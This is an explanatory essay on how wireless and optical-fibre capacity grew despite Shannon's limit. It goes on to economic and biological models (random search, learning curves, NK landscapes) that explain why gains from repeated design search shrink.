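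Suppose a city has 210 radio channels. A single transmitter can carry 210 calls at once. If the operator builds 70 cells and splits the channels evenly among the cells in each group of seven, each cell has 30 channels and the network can carry 2,100 calls. Halving the radius of the cells makes room for 280 cells, which can carry 8,400 calls on the same 210 channels.

The calls don't overwhelm each other because relative signal strength depends on the ratio between a phone's distances to the interfering tower and to its own. In a built-up area, a radio signal weakens roughly with the fourth power of distance. If the nearest other tower on the same channel is four times as far away as the phone's own tower, its signal arrives 4⁴ = 256 times weaker, or 24 dB down. Halving every distance strengthens both signals by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 24 dB. By Shannon's formula, each call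 then has the same capacity as before, but the city can carry four times as many calls.

A 1,600-fold gain from this method requires shrinking cells to a fortieth of their former radius. The gain depended on inventions such as passing a call from one cell to the next without dropping it, but operators got most of it by building more base stations.

Splitting cells works less well as they shrink. At short range a phone often has a clear line of sight to several towers, so their signals weaken only with the square of distance. The unwanted signal in the example is then only 16 times weaker instead of 256, which roughly halves the capacity of each call. Splitting also does little once each cell serves a single user, who already has the cell's full capacity.

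Cost is another obstacle. In 2008, leasing a site for a typical urban base station cost more than $1,000 a month, and Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite a study that put total running costs at $60,000 a year. They proposed femtocells, small base stations that customers would install at home and that would cost the operator about $200 a year to run.

But customers would put these boxes wherever they liked, so operators couldn't plan the frequencies. Chandrasekhar and colleagues consider a phone that is connected to a tower 500 metres away but stands 30 metres from somebody else's femtocell. The phone transmits strongly enough to reach the tower, so its signal arrives at the femtocell 49 dB stronger than the signal from the femtocell's own user. The coding used in networks of the time suppressed 21 dB of that. This left the interference 28 dB stronger than the user's signal, or about 600 times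 as strong, which made reception impossible.

### Several antennas at once

Instead of building more sites, an operator can put several antennas on each base station and phone. Radio waves bounce off walls and vehicles, so every pair of antennas has a slightly different path between them. A receiver that knows all the paths can separate several streams of data sent at the same time on the same frequency. With n antennas at each end and the power divided equally among them, the capacity is

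C = B × the sum, over i from 1 to n, of log₂(1 + λᵢ × S / (n × N))

S is the total signal power that one receiving antenna picks up, and λᵢ measures how well the surroundings carry the i-th stream. In the best surroundings, every λ equals n and capacity is n times that of a single pair. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, four antennas at each end then carry 26.6 bits per second per hertz, compared with 6.66 for a single pair. If all the paths are nearly identical, as can happen when the two ends are far apart and nothing reflects the waves, one λ equals n² and the rest are zero. Four antennas at each end then carry only 8.65 bits per second per hertz, 30% more than a single pair.

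The receiver also has to measure the paths. Each transmitting antenna sends a known signal, called a pilot, which takes up time that could carry data and must be repeated whenever the phone or anything around it moves. Suppose the paths stay the same for 200 time slots and each antenna's pilot takes one slot. With 100 antennas at each end, pilots take half of the time, so the link carries the same amount of data as 50 streams would if no pilots were needed. With 150 antennas, pilots take three quarters of the time, and the equivalent falls to 37.5 streams. Pilots from neighbouring cells also interfere with each other, which makes the measurements less accurate.

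Cooper later ran ArrayComm, which sold such antennas for base stations, and claimed in Electronic Design's *Martin Cooper* that they could serve five to 50 times as many people. His company stood to gain from the claim, and the wide range suggests that the improvement depends heavily on the surroundings.

### Was the physical layer finished?

Around 2010, researchers debated whether any important work remained in the physical layer, the part of a network that turns bits into waves and back. Those who thought it was finished could point to codes that had nearly reached Shannon's limit. *Design Considerations for a 5G Network Architecture* (2017) reflects this view. It describes most modulation and coding as unable to become more efficient, at a time when the designers of fifth-generation (5G) networks expected to need 1,000 times the traffic capacity of 2010. The paper looks for the increase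 in a sum of Shannon's formula over every channel in every cell:

total capacity ≈ sum over cells and channels of Bᵢ × log₂(1 + Pᵢ/N)

where Pᵢ is the signal power in channel i. The total can grow through more terms in the sum or more bandwidth in each, even if nobody improves the codes.

Shannon's formula covers one transmitter and one receiver. There is no general formula for the capacity of links that interfere with each other. Even for two transmitter-receiver pairs, theorists know the limit only to within about one bit per second per hertz for each pair. So nobody can show that a whole network is close to its ceiling, even when every code in it is close to the limit for a single link.

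The design of 5G drew on both views. A single 4G channel is at most 20 megahertz wide, while a 5G channel below 6 gigahertz can be up to 100, which allows five times the data rate at the same S/N. Many 5G base stations also have 64 or more antennas. For 6G, which the industry plans to launch around 2030, the International Telecommunication Union has suggested aiming for 1.5 to 3 times as many bits per hertz as 5G. On a single link at 20 dB, tripling the bits per hertz through power alone would take about 10,000 times as much of it, so the increase has to come mainly from more antennas and better control of interference. Governments will also consider opening new frequencies around 7 to 8 gigahertz to mobile networks in 2027.

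### Why brighter light stops helping in glass

Optical fibres carry most long-distance data as infrared light in a thin core of silica glass. The light weakens as it travels, so links over long distances need amplifiers, each of which adds noise. In Shannon's formula, capacity rises with signal power, but in glass this holds only up to a certain power.

Bright light slightly changes how fast light travels through glass (the Kerr effect), so each channel in a fibre disturbs itself and the channels at neighbouring wavelengths. Partha Mitra and Jason Stark of Bell Labs argued in 2001 that this makes capacity peak and then fall as signal power increases. René-Jean Essiambre and colleagues calculated the peak in detail in 2010.

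Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Silica Assumptions*, describe the interference as extra noise that grows with roughly the cube of the power in each channel. If P is that power, N the amplifier noise and η (eta) a constant that depends on the fibre, then

S/N = P / (N + η × P³)

At low power the first term in the bracket dominates, and doubling P nearly doubles the ratio. At high power the second term dominates, and raising P lowers the ratio. The ratio peaks when the interference equals half the amplifier noise. If it peaks at 100, doubling the power from there makes the interference eight times as strong, which lowers S/N to 60 and capacity per hertz by 11%. The best power is typically 1 to 1.6 milliwatts for a channel 50 gigahertz wide.

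This peak is less certain than Shannon's theorem because the calculation treats the interference as random noise, although the data in all the channels determine it exactly. A receiver with access to the signals in every channel could in principle undo some of the interference, as receivers already do for distortion within a single channel, so the true capacity of glass fibre may be higher.

### More bands and more cores

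If more power no longer helps, the formula shows that capacity can grow only through more bandwidth or more paths. Commercial systems use up to about 10 terahertz of bandwidth in two wavelength ranges, the C and L bands, where amplifiers work well and glass is most transparent. Mediasat's *Chinese engineers push fiber to 3.2 Pbps on commercial hardware* (2026) quotes an engineer who puts the limit of standard fibre in these bands at around 100 terabits per second (Tb/s).

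Researchers have since gone well past that figure by building amplifiers for other bands. *World Record* (2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), reports sending 450 Tb/s through 39 kilometres of fibre already installed under London, using 42.4 terahertz of bandwidth, more than four times as much as a commercial system. NICT's *Novel Transmission Technique Enables World Record 430 Tb/s* (2025) reports reaching 430 Tb/s with only 30.1 terahertz by tripling the capacity of one band. It did this with commercial fibre whose core is wide enough for light of shorter wavelengths to travel in three distinct patterns, called modes, each of which can carry its own data.

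A fibre with several cores adds paths more obviously. NICT's *World Record Optical Fiber Transmission Capacity Doubles to 22.9 Petabits per Second* (2023) describes what is still the highest capacity reported for any single fibre, 22.9 petabits per second (22,900 Tb/s). That fibre had 38 cores with three modes each, or 114 paths. The last column below shows the capacity divided by the bandwidth and the number of paths.

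| Result | Paths | Bandwidth (THz) | Capacity (Tb/s) | Bits per second per hertz and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fibre, 2024 | 1 | 37.5 | 402 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary installed fibre, 2026 | 1 | 42.4 | 450 | 10.6 |
| 38 cores with three modes, 2023 | 114 | 18.8 | 22,900 | 10.7 |

The largest capacity in the table, 22.9 petabits per second, is more than 50 times the others, but every path in the table carries almost the same amount of data per hertz. The extra cores and modes multiplied capacity by 114, while better error correction would have raised it by 8%, to 24.7 petabits per second.

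These results cover short distances, and all but the London one come from laboratory fibres. The 402, 430 and 450 Tb/s figures are estimates that assume an ideal code. Longer links need more amplifiers, which add noise, so each path carries less. GlobeNewswire's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026) reports that the Japanese company NTT needed three bands to do this. An earlier experiment described by NICT (2025) sent 138 Tb/s over 12,345 kilometres through four cores, or about 35 Tb/s per core.

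In October 2026 the Chinese state-owned group CICT announced that it had sent data at 3.2 petabits per second over 10.3 kilometres of 24-core fibre. Its equipment decoded the data as it arrived, whereas many laboratory records are set by recording the signal and processing it afterwards. CICT calls this 32 times the capacity of a standard fibre. The cores account for a factor of 24, leaving only about 1.3 for an additional band and everything else. Tom's Hardware's *3.2 Petabits per second real-time optical fiber transfer speed world record* notes that laboratories have reached 5.29 petabits per second on similar fibre. According to Gameblog's *12 minutes, c’est le délai nécessaire à la Chine*, no peer-reviewed paper had appeared when CICT announced the result.

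Adding paths does not necessarily make data cheaper to send. Light leaks between neighbouring cores and modes mix, so the receiver has to separate the signals with the same mathematics used in multiple-antenna radio. Each path also needs its own transmitters and receivers, so although a 24-core fibre saves space and cable, much of the equipment at its ends costs about as much as it would for 24 separate fibres.

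### Replacing the glass with air

The lowest loss in a silica fibre fell by only about 9% between 1985 and 2024, from 0.154 dB per kilometre to 0.1396. Tiny irregularities in the glass scatter shorter wavelengths, and the glass itself absorbs longer ones. The two losses together are smallest near 1,550 nanometres, and better purification can't remove either.

A hollow-core fibre avoids most of both by guiding the light through air. Early designs lost more than 1 dB per kilometre. Newer ones surround the core with nested glass tubes whose walls are about 500 nanometres thick, so that they reflect light of the chosen wavelengths back into the core. According to Saber and Jiang, the best reported loss for this type fell from 0.65 dB per kilometre in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022.

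*Hollow core DNANF optical fiber with <0.11 dB/km Loss* (Chen, Petrovich and colleagues, 2024) first reported a loss below that of silica. The fibre was only about 4 kilometres long, too short for an accurate measurement, and different methods gave values between 0.055 and 0.11 dB per kilometre. In 2025 the same group measured 0.091 dB per kilometre at 1,550 nanometres in a 15-kilometre fibre, and the different methods agreed (Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues, *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre*). Most of the team work for Microsoft, which uses such fibres in its network.

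Over 100 kilometres, the best glass fibre transmits 4% of the light and this hollow-core fibre transmits 12%. With the same power and noise, the extra 4.9 dB would raise the capacity of a link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB by about a quarter. The wider range of usable wavelengths could matter more. The hollow-core fibre's loss stays below 0.2 dB per kilometre over 66 terahertz, excluding narrow bands that gases in the core absorb, compared with 26 terahertz for silica. But engineers can use that bandwidth only where they have suitable amplifiers.

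Air also nearly removes the Kerr effect, which Saber and Jiang estimate is about a thousand times weaker than in glass. The constant η is proportional to the square of the effect's strength, so it falls about a millionfold, and both the best power and the S/N at that power rise 100-fold. A link whose S/N peaked at 20 dB in glass would peak at 40 dB in air, where Shannon's formula gives 13.3 bits per second per hertz instead of 6.66. Even nearly removing the effect that stopped engineers from raising the power would therefore only double the link's capacity per hertz.

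In practice, engineers can't get all of this gain because they reach other limits first. Amplifiers become inefficient at high power, and the transmitter and receiver add noise. Some light also strays into slower modes and returns out of step with the signal, and lowering the power doesn't help. Carbon dioxide and water vapour in the core absorb particular wavelengths. In a trial over 206.5 kilometres of commercial hollow-core cable between mainland China and Hong Kong, engineers adjusted the power and data rate of every channel to work around this absorption, and reached 51.3 Tb/s without an amplifier along the way. Franco describes the method in *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km*.

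The new loss floor is also uncertain. Petrovich and colleagues' model gives 0.07 dB per kilometre for a perfect version of their fibre. Widening the core from 29.5 to 50 micrometres would reduce this to 0.018, but the fibre would need a thicker, stiffer glass structure, and its minimum bend radius would grow from 4.2 to 16 centimetres. The manufacturer YOFC has since claimed 0.032, according to *创全球最低传输损耗纪录！长飞空芯光纤衰减突破至0.032dB/km* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is close to the model's figure for a 40-micrometre core, but it comes from the company itself, and losses this low are difficult to measure.

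Hollow-core fibre changed the practical ceiling by changing the underlying principle, as the move from hot filaments to electrical discharges did in lighting. Shannon's limit stayed the same, as it did with smaller cells and additional cores. Total capacity grew mainly because engineers increased the bandwidth, the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of links, all inputs to Shannon's formula. During much of this growth, a chart of bits per hertz on a single link would have shown a technology close to its ceiling.

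Engineers have far less room to reduce delay than to increase capacity, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. Global Times' *China completes world's 1st 1,000-km bidirectional transmission test with hollow-core fiber* reports a one-way delay of 3.43 milliseconds over a 1,007-kilometre link. Over the same distance, a signal would take about 4.9 milliseconds in glass fibre and light would take 3.36 milliseconds in a vacuum. Hollow-core fibre has brought the delay per kilometre to within about 2% of the physical minimum, so any larger saving has to come from a shorter route.

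## Why repeated search gives shrinking gains

Fishing-out, the depletion of easily found improvements, could help explain why chip research became less productive while chips were still far below any physical ceiling. If engineers keep trying new designs and adopt only those that beat the current one, successes become rarer as the current design gets better.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

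In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building a given plane fell by a steady percentage each time total production doubled. Economists call this relation a learning curve. John Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) explained it as the result of random search within a fixed population of possible methods.

In the simplest version, an engineer draws a production method at random on each attempt and adopts it if it is cheaper than the current one. Each method's cost per unit is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance that a new method is cheaper is also c, so half of all attempts succeed when the cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred when it is 0.01.

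To find the average cost after t attempts, suppose the engineer makes one more. All t + 1 draws come from the same population, so each is equally likely to be the cheapest, and the last one is the cheapest with probability 1/(t + 1). But the chance that the last draw beats the others is, on average, the same as the cost they had already reached. The average cost is therefore

c(t) = 1 / (1 + t)

The cost falls to a tenth after 9 attempts, a hundredth after 99 and a thousandth after 999. Each success halves the cost on average, at any stage of the search, but when the cost halves, the average wait for the next success doubles. If c is the current cost as a fraction of the starting cost, the expected saving per attempt is the chance of success times the average saving, or c × c/2. A tenfold fall in cost therefore reduces the expected saving a hundredfold.

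### How the supply of good designs matters

Successes become rarer no matter how costs are spread. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, points out that the second idea in a random series beats the first with probability 1/2, and the hundredth beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/100. On average, a thousand ideas produce about 7.5 record-breakers, and a million produce about 14.

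The size of each gain does depend on how quickly designs become scarce as performance rises. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a general rule that after K random attempts, the share of all designs better than the best one found is about 1/K, with some random variation. After a thousand attempts, for example, only about a thousandth of designs are better than the best one found. The table applies this rule to four populations of designs. Their units are arbitrary, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful.

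| How performance x is spread | Share of designs better than x | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | Best of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, up to a hard limit of 1 | 1 − x | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Bell curve | Falls faster than exponentially | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential tail | exp(−x) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Power-law tail | 1/x³ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If performance has a hard limit and the share of designs within a distance g of it is proportional to gᵏ, the gap between the best design found and the limit after K attempts is proportional to K^(−1/k). The first row has k = 1, so a thousand times as many attempts make the gap a thousand times smaller. With k = 3, designs near the limit are scarcer, and the same increase in attempts makes the gap only ten times smaller.

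With an exponential tail, performance has no limit but grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, K, so each thousandfold increase in attempts adds the same 6.9 units. With a power-law tail, in which the share of designs that perform better than x is proportional to x^(−β), performance grows as K^(1/β). Each thousandfold increase in attempts then multiplies performance by the same factor, which is ten when β = 3.

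Progress can stop even where performance has no limit. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) considers plant breeders who test new crop varieties whose yields follow an exponential distribution. The breeders should stop once another trial would cost more than its expected gain over all future harvests. Yields then stay level indefinitely, although better varieties exist.

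### Steady growth from rising effort

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used random search to explain a puzzle about the American economy. The number of industrial researchers had grown enormously, yet productivity grew no faster and American inventors took out about as many patents a year as before. In his model an idea earns a patent only if it beats all earlier ones for the same product, so

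patents per year ∝ research this year / all past research

If research grows by 5% a year, the total of past research eventually grows by 5% too, and the number of patents stays constant.

For productivity to grow steadily as well, the average patent must bring the same percentage improvement however advanced the technology already is. Kortum showed that only a power-law tail has this property. In the last row of the table, one in eight of the designs that beat 10 also beats 20, and one in eight of those that beat 100 also beats 200. The result is

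growth rate of performance = growth rate of total research / β

In the model, progress continues at a constant rate as long as research keeps growing. Research productivity falls throughout, even though the model has no physical ceiling.

Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips fit the model badly. Research effort grew by about 7% a year and transistor density by 35%, so β would have to be about 0.2. A tenfold increase in attempts would then raise density more than 100,000-fold. Random trials from a fixed population seem very unlikely to do that, so chip engineers must have had better ways to search or kept finding new kinds of design. For industry in general, Kortum reports estimates of 1/β that are mostly below 0.1. At 0.1, doubling total past research raises productivity by only 7%.

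### When a change to one part affects others

Muth's engineer replaces a whole method at once, but most products consist of parts that affect each other. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extended his model to a product with many components, each with its own cost. Changing any component affects d components, itself and d − 1 others. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

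1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that a change to it affects.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

A second number, γ (gamma), describes how hard it is to improve a single component. The share of a component's possible versions that cost less than c is proportional to c^γ, so a higher γ means cheap versions are scarcer.

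Interaction slows progress because several new costs have to be low at the same time. Suppose γ is 1 and each component's cost lies between 0 and 1. The chance that a random draw costs less than 0.1 is 10% for one component. The chance that two components together cost less than 0.1 is 0.5%, and for three it is 0.017%. In general the chance of success falls with the power γd of the cost already reached, and after many attempts

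cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

| γd | Cost after doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 6 | 89% | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

The row for γd = 3 is close to a typical industrial learning curve, in which costs fall to about 80% of their previous level with each doubling of production. If a firm has already made 1,000 attempts, it needs 7,000 more to halve its costs and 999,000 more to reduce them to a tenth. We can't infer from the learning curve alone why progress is this slow, because three interacting components that are each easy to improve (γ = 1, d = 3) give the same curve as independent components that are each hard to improve (γ = 3, d = 1).

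A product with more components has a longer initial period in which costs fall more slowly than the formula implies, because each attempt changes a smaller part of the product. The total number of components doesn't affect the exponent.

If the total number of attempts doubles every ten years, costs fall by 21% per decade. If the firm instead makes the same number of attempts every year, the total doubles between years 10 and 20, again by year 40 and again by year 80, so each further 21% fall takes twice as long as the one before.

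### Bottlenecks and jerky progress

In real products, some components affect many others and some affect few. Engineers can make a component cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it. In the long run, its cost falls at the pace set by the easiest of these changes, the one that disturbs the fewest components. If even that change disturbs many components, the component improves slowly and becomes a bottleneck.

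Suppose two components start at the same cost, and one's cost falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts, the other's to the fourth root. After 10,000 attempts, the first costs a hundredth of its original price and the second a tenth. The second now makes up 91% of the total, so further work on the first barely lowers the total. Memory cells have become a similar bottleneck in making chips denser.

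McNerney and colleagues simulated products with seven components to see how bottlenecks affect the path of progress. When four components were tied for slowest to improve, the total cost fell fairly smoothly, because gains in one or another of them came often enough to average out. When a single component was slowest, the total cost fell in irregular steps, because attempts to improve that component rarely succeeded but a success could lower the total sharply. The long plateaus and sudden jumps that Sood and colleagues found in real technologies could have arisen partly in this way, with no ceiling involved.

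The model implies that products with fewer interactions should improve faster. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, were the first to test this across different technologies. They estimated interactions from patents and found that technologies with fewer interactions tended to improve faster. The estimate is indirect, and a technology's pace also depends on γ, which nobody has found a good way to measure separately.

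### A floor turns the learning curve into an S-curve

So far costs could fall arbitrarily close to zero. In practice a product needs some minimum of material and energy. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) gives Muth's result for this case, which amounts to

average cost = floor + constant × (number of attempts)^(−1/k)

where k describes how scarce methods become near the floor. The next table uses k = 3 and a starting cost of 100, first without a floor and then with a floor of 10. The last column is the output per unit of cost in the version with a floor, set to 1 at the start.

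| Attempts | Cost, no floor | Cost, floor of 10 | Fall from row above, with floor | Output per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | | 1.0 |
| 8 | 50 | 55 | 45% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 25 | 32.5 | 41% | 3.1 |
| 512 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 35% | 4.7 |
| 4,096 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 26% | 6.4 |
| 32,768 | 3.1 | 12.8 | 18% | 7.8 |
| 262,144 | 1.6 | 11.4 | 11% | 8.8 |

On a chart with logarithmic scales, the costs without a floor form a straight line, while those with a floor start almost parallel to it and then flatten. With a floor, output per unit of cost rises by 0.8 in the first step, by about 1.7 in the middle and by 1.0 in the last, as on an S-curve with a ceiling of 10.

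If the total number of attempts grows by a constant percentage a year, the part of the cost above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage too. Writing A for that part at the start and b for the rate at which it shrinks gives

output per unit of cost = 1 / (floor + A·exp(−bt))

This is the logistic curve, with L = 1/floor and a = A/floor. Random search with a floor can therefore produce Foster's S-curve against time, but only if effort keeps growing. With the same number of attempts every year, each row of the table would take about eight times as long to reach as the one before, so performance would approach the ceiling very slowly.

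### What random search leaves out

An engineer who understands a technology doesn't draw designs at random. Once lamp makers knew that a hotter filament gives more visible light, they could ignore every material with a low melting point. McNerney and colleagues accept that "an intelligent designer should be able to do better". They also suggest a version of the model in which each attempt starts from the current design. In that version, gains could continue without shrinking in percentage terms. For example, if every attempt had a 1% chance of cutting the cost by a tenth, however low the cost already was, attempts would never become less productive. However, a search that makes only small changes to an existing design can get stuck at a local optimum.

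People also differ in how much they learn from failure. *Quantifying dynamics of failure* followed repeated attempts by grant applicants, start-up founders and others. Those who eventually succeeded improved from one attempt to the next, while others did not, and random search can't explain this difference.

The model also keeps the population of designs fixed, but research can make new designs available to search. Evenson and Kislev give the example of sugarcane in Barbados. From the 1880s, breeders grew seedlings from random crosses and selected the best. They produced ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 they began choosing parent plants for particular traits, and within ten years they had 14 new commercial varieties.

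| Breeding programme, 1929–1939 | Seedlings tested per successful variety |
|---|---|
| Random crosses | 13,000 |
| Chosen parents, first five varieties | 1,800 |
| Chosen parents, next nine varieties | 2,700 |

Returns also diminished within the new programme, but much more slowly than in Muth's model. If only a new record had counted as a success, nine further successes would have required thousands of times as many seedlings as the first five. Breeders could probably sell a variety that wasn't the best so far, so the figures support the direction of the model's prediction but not its size. In Evenson and Kislev's own model, long-run yields rise only as fast as basic research improves the population that breeders search.

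### Combining ideas

New designs can also come from combining old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each ingredient, ten ingredients allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 recipes, and twenty allow more than a million. Jones shows that such rapid growth in combinations removes the need for Kortum's power-law tail. With an exponential tail, performance grows like the logarithm of the number of recipes tried. N ingredients allow 2ᴺ recipes, and the logarithm of 2ᴺ is proportional to N. Performance therefore grows by 3% a year if the number of ingredients grows by 3% a year and researchers evaluate every recipe. Evaluating every recipe is demanding, because thirty ingredients already allow a billion.

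The two theories have different implications for patents because Kortum's predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas and Jones's predicts a rising one. American patenting was flat for decades, but *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* notes that applications rose sharply from the mid-1980s. Jones treats the long-run growth in patents and scientific papers as support for his theory, though changes in what inventors choose to patent could also raise patent counts.

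In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) build a similar model from ideas about how things work, such as trapping light inside a glass fibre. At each step, every idea is paired with another, and each pair yields a new idea with probability P. The number of ideas therefore grows exponentially, by a fraction P/2 per step, or 12.5% when P is 0.25.

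They then add a more realistic rule, that a combination can use each basic idea only once. With N basic ideas, the pool can hold at most 2ᴺ − 1 ideas, or 1,023 if N is 10. In the simulation, the pool grows exponentially, slows and stops, tracing an S-curve that levels off because ideas run out, not because of a law of physics. Each new basic idea from science roughly doubles the limit. When science supplied such ideas often enough, or when the pool started with 20 of them, growth stayed close to exponential. When the pool started with five and new ones came rarely, it grew about a third as fast and repeatedly stalled.

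To explain why technologies improve at such different rates, Basnet and Magee combine the growth of this pool with McNerney and colleagues' interactions:

improvement rate = growth rate of ideas × A / d

A measures how strongly performance responds to changes in a design's dimensions. Making every feature of a chip 10% smaller raises the computation per second in a given volume by about 37%, so A is 3. For a combustion engine, where a larger cylinder loses proportionally less heat, A is at most about 1. Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. The difference in A would explain a factor of three, and interactions or something else would have to explain the rest. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that comparing two technologies is not a rigorous test.

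The exponential growth in Basnet and Magee's model also depends on rising effort, because inventors must try more pairs at each step as the pool of ideas grows. If they could try only five pairs per step, they would add 1.25 ideas on average, whatever the size of the pool. That would enlarge a pool of ten ideas by 12.5%, but a pool of a thousand by only 0.125%. Basnet and Magee answer that all technologies draw on the same pool, so one industry can keep improving at a steady rate without doing more research itself, as long as research elsewhere keeps growing.

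## Interacting parts and designs that are hard to improve

Engineers who improve a product one change at a time can run out of changes that help, even with plenty of untried ideas, because the parts of a product affect each other. Researchers describe this with a design landscape, which is the set of all possible designs and the performance of each. Designs that differ in one part are neighbours, and height represents performance. A local optimum is a peak lower than the highest one, so no single change improves it, although a better design exists elsewhere. A landscape with many such peaks is called rugged.

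### A landscape with three parts

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model of rugged landscapes in the 1980s to study how genes evolve. A design has N parts, and each part's contribution to performance depends on its own version and on the versions of K other parts:

performance = (sum of the N contributions) / N

Kauffman gave each contribution a random value between 0 and 1 for every combination of versions that affects it.

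A design with N = 3 and K = 1 is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose parts A, B and C each come in an old and a new version. A's contribution also depends on B, B's on C and C's on A. To keep the arithmetic short, all three parts use the same four values.

| Version of the part | Version of the part it depends on | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.6 |
| Old | New | 0.3 |
| New | Old | 0.2 |
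| New | New | 0.9 |

With three old parts, performance is 0.6. If an engineer replaces only A, A contributes 0.2 because B is still old, and C drops to 0.3 because it depends on A. B still contributes 0.6, so the average falls to 0.37. The result is the same whichever part the engineer replaces first.

| New parts | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.90 |

The old design is a local optimum, so an engineer who changes one part at a time and keeps only improvements will never reach the all-new design, even though it is 50% better.

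The outcome also depends on where the search starts and how it proceeds. If the search starts from a design with one new part, all three possible changes improve it. An engineer who always takes the largest gain goes back to the old design. One who picks an improvement at random has a two-in-three chance of adding a second new part, after which the only improvement leads to the best design.

### From one peak to countless peaks

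If K is 0, the best version of each part doesn't depend on the other parts, so the landscape has a single peak. If each part has two versions, a climber reaches that peak in at most N steps.

If K is N − 1, every part affects every other, so changing any part redraws all the contributions. A design's performance then has nothing to do with that of its neighbours. A design is a peak if it beats all N of them, and since each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, the chance is 1/(N + 1). With 2ᴺ possible designs, the average number of peaks is

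2ᴺ / (N + 1)

This gives 2 peaks for three parts and about 93 for ten. The next table compares the two extremes for 100 parts.

| | K = 0 | K = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of peaks | 1 | About 10²⁸ |
| Performance of an average design | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Performance at an average peak | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Performance of the best design | 0.67 | About 0.81 |

When parts don't interact, each part ends up with the better of two random values, which averages two thirds. When every part interacts with every other, each design's score is the average of its own 100 random values, so nearly all designs score close to 0.5. An average peak is the best of only 101 such designs, while the highest peak is the best of all 2¹⁰⁰.

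Interactions therefore raise the best possible performance but lower what a climber can expect to reach. At K = 99, even a far more capable designer could find the best design only by luck, because testing one design reveals nothing about any other. Landscapes with fewer interactions are easier to search. In Kauffman's simulations, climbers reached the highest performance, about 0.7, when each part depended on a few others.

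### Short steps and long jumps

A firm can escape a local optimum by changing many parts at once. Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (2000), in *Optimal search on a technology landscape*, asked how far a firm should jump. The answer depends on how closely a design's performance matches that of designs with d parts changed. In the NK model the correlation is

ρ(d) = (1 − d/N) × (1 − K/(N − 1))ᵈ

The first factor is the chance that a given part keeps its version, and the second is the chance that none of the d changes affects it through an interaction.

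On average, designs at distance d keep a fraction ρ of the current design's lead over the average design. They also vary around that level, by √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of all designs. Kauffman and colleagues consider a firm that tries six designs at the same distance, and take the best of them to be about one standard deviation above the average for that distance. If the current lead is z standard deviations, the best of the six has a lead of about

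ρ × z + √(1 − ρ²)

A long jump makes ρ small, which loses the lead but spreads the results widely, while a short step keeps most of the lead but can't gain much. The best compromise is at ρ = z / √(1 + z²). The table applies this to a product with 100 parts and K = 5.

| Current lead, in standard deviations | Best number of parts to change | Expected gain from six attempts, in standard deviations |
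|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 or more | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5 or 6 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.16 |

When a design leads by nearly six standard deviations, the best of six single-part changes is on average no better than the current design. Changing many parts at once almost always produces a much worse design.

The same researchers describe simulations in a patent application, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2001). From a design near the average, the best jump changed around 50 of 100 parts when interactions were few or absent, and around five when each part interacted with about five others. The five-part jump is shorter than the table gives for an exactly average design, but it fits a starting design one standard deviation above average, which scores only 0.53. From highly efficient designs, it was best to search only the immediate neighbourhood.

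In the full model, an attempt also costs more when it changes more parts, which favours changing fewer parts at a time. Firms can therefore have good reason to refine a mature product instead of redesigning it. Their gains still shrink, even though these firms, unlike Muth's engineer, build on their current design.

### Factories and organizations

Auerswald and colleagues, including Kauffman, applied the NK model to factories in 2000. They describe a production process as a recipe of N operations, each with a fixed number of settings. For example, a factory might move boxes by forklift or by conveyor belt. Ten operations with three settings each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 recipes. The labour an operation needs depends on its own setting and on the settings of some other operations. Workers try changes as they produce, and the firm adopts those that save labour.

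The simulated costs fall along learning curves like those of real factories when the model is given suitable numbers of operations, settings and interactions. This is only a modest test of the model, because the researchers could choose those numbers to fit the real curves.

McNerney and colleagues simplified this model, and in their version costs fall more slowly when components interact more. One simplification is that each component has an unlimited number of possible versions, so there is always a cheaper combination left to find. If the number of settings is fixed, a factory can reach a recipe that no single change improves, and its learning curve then flattens well above the lowest possible cost.

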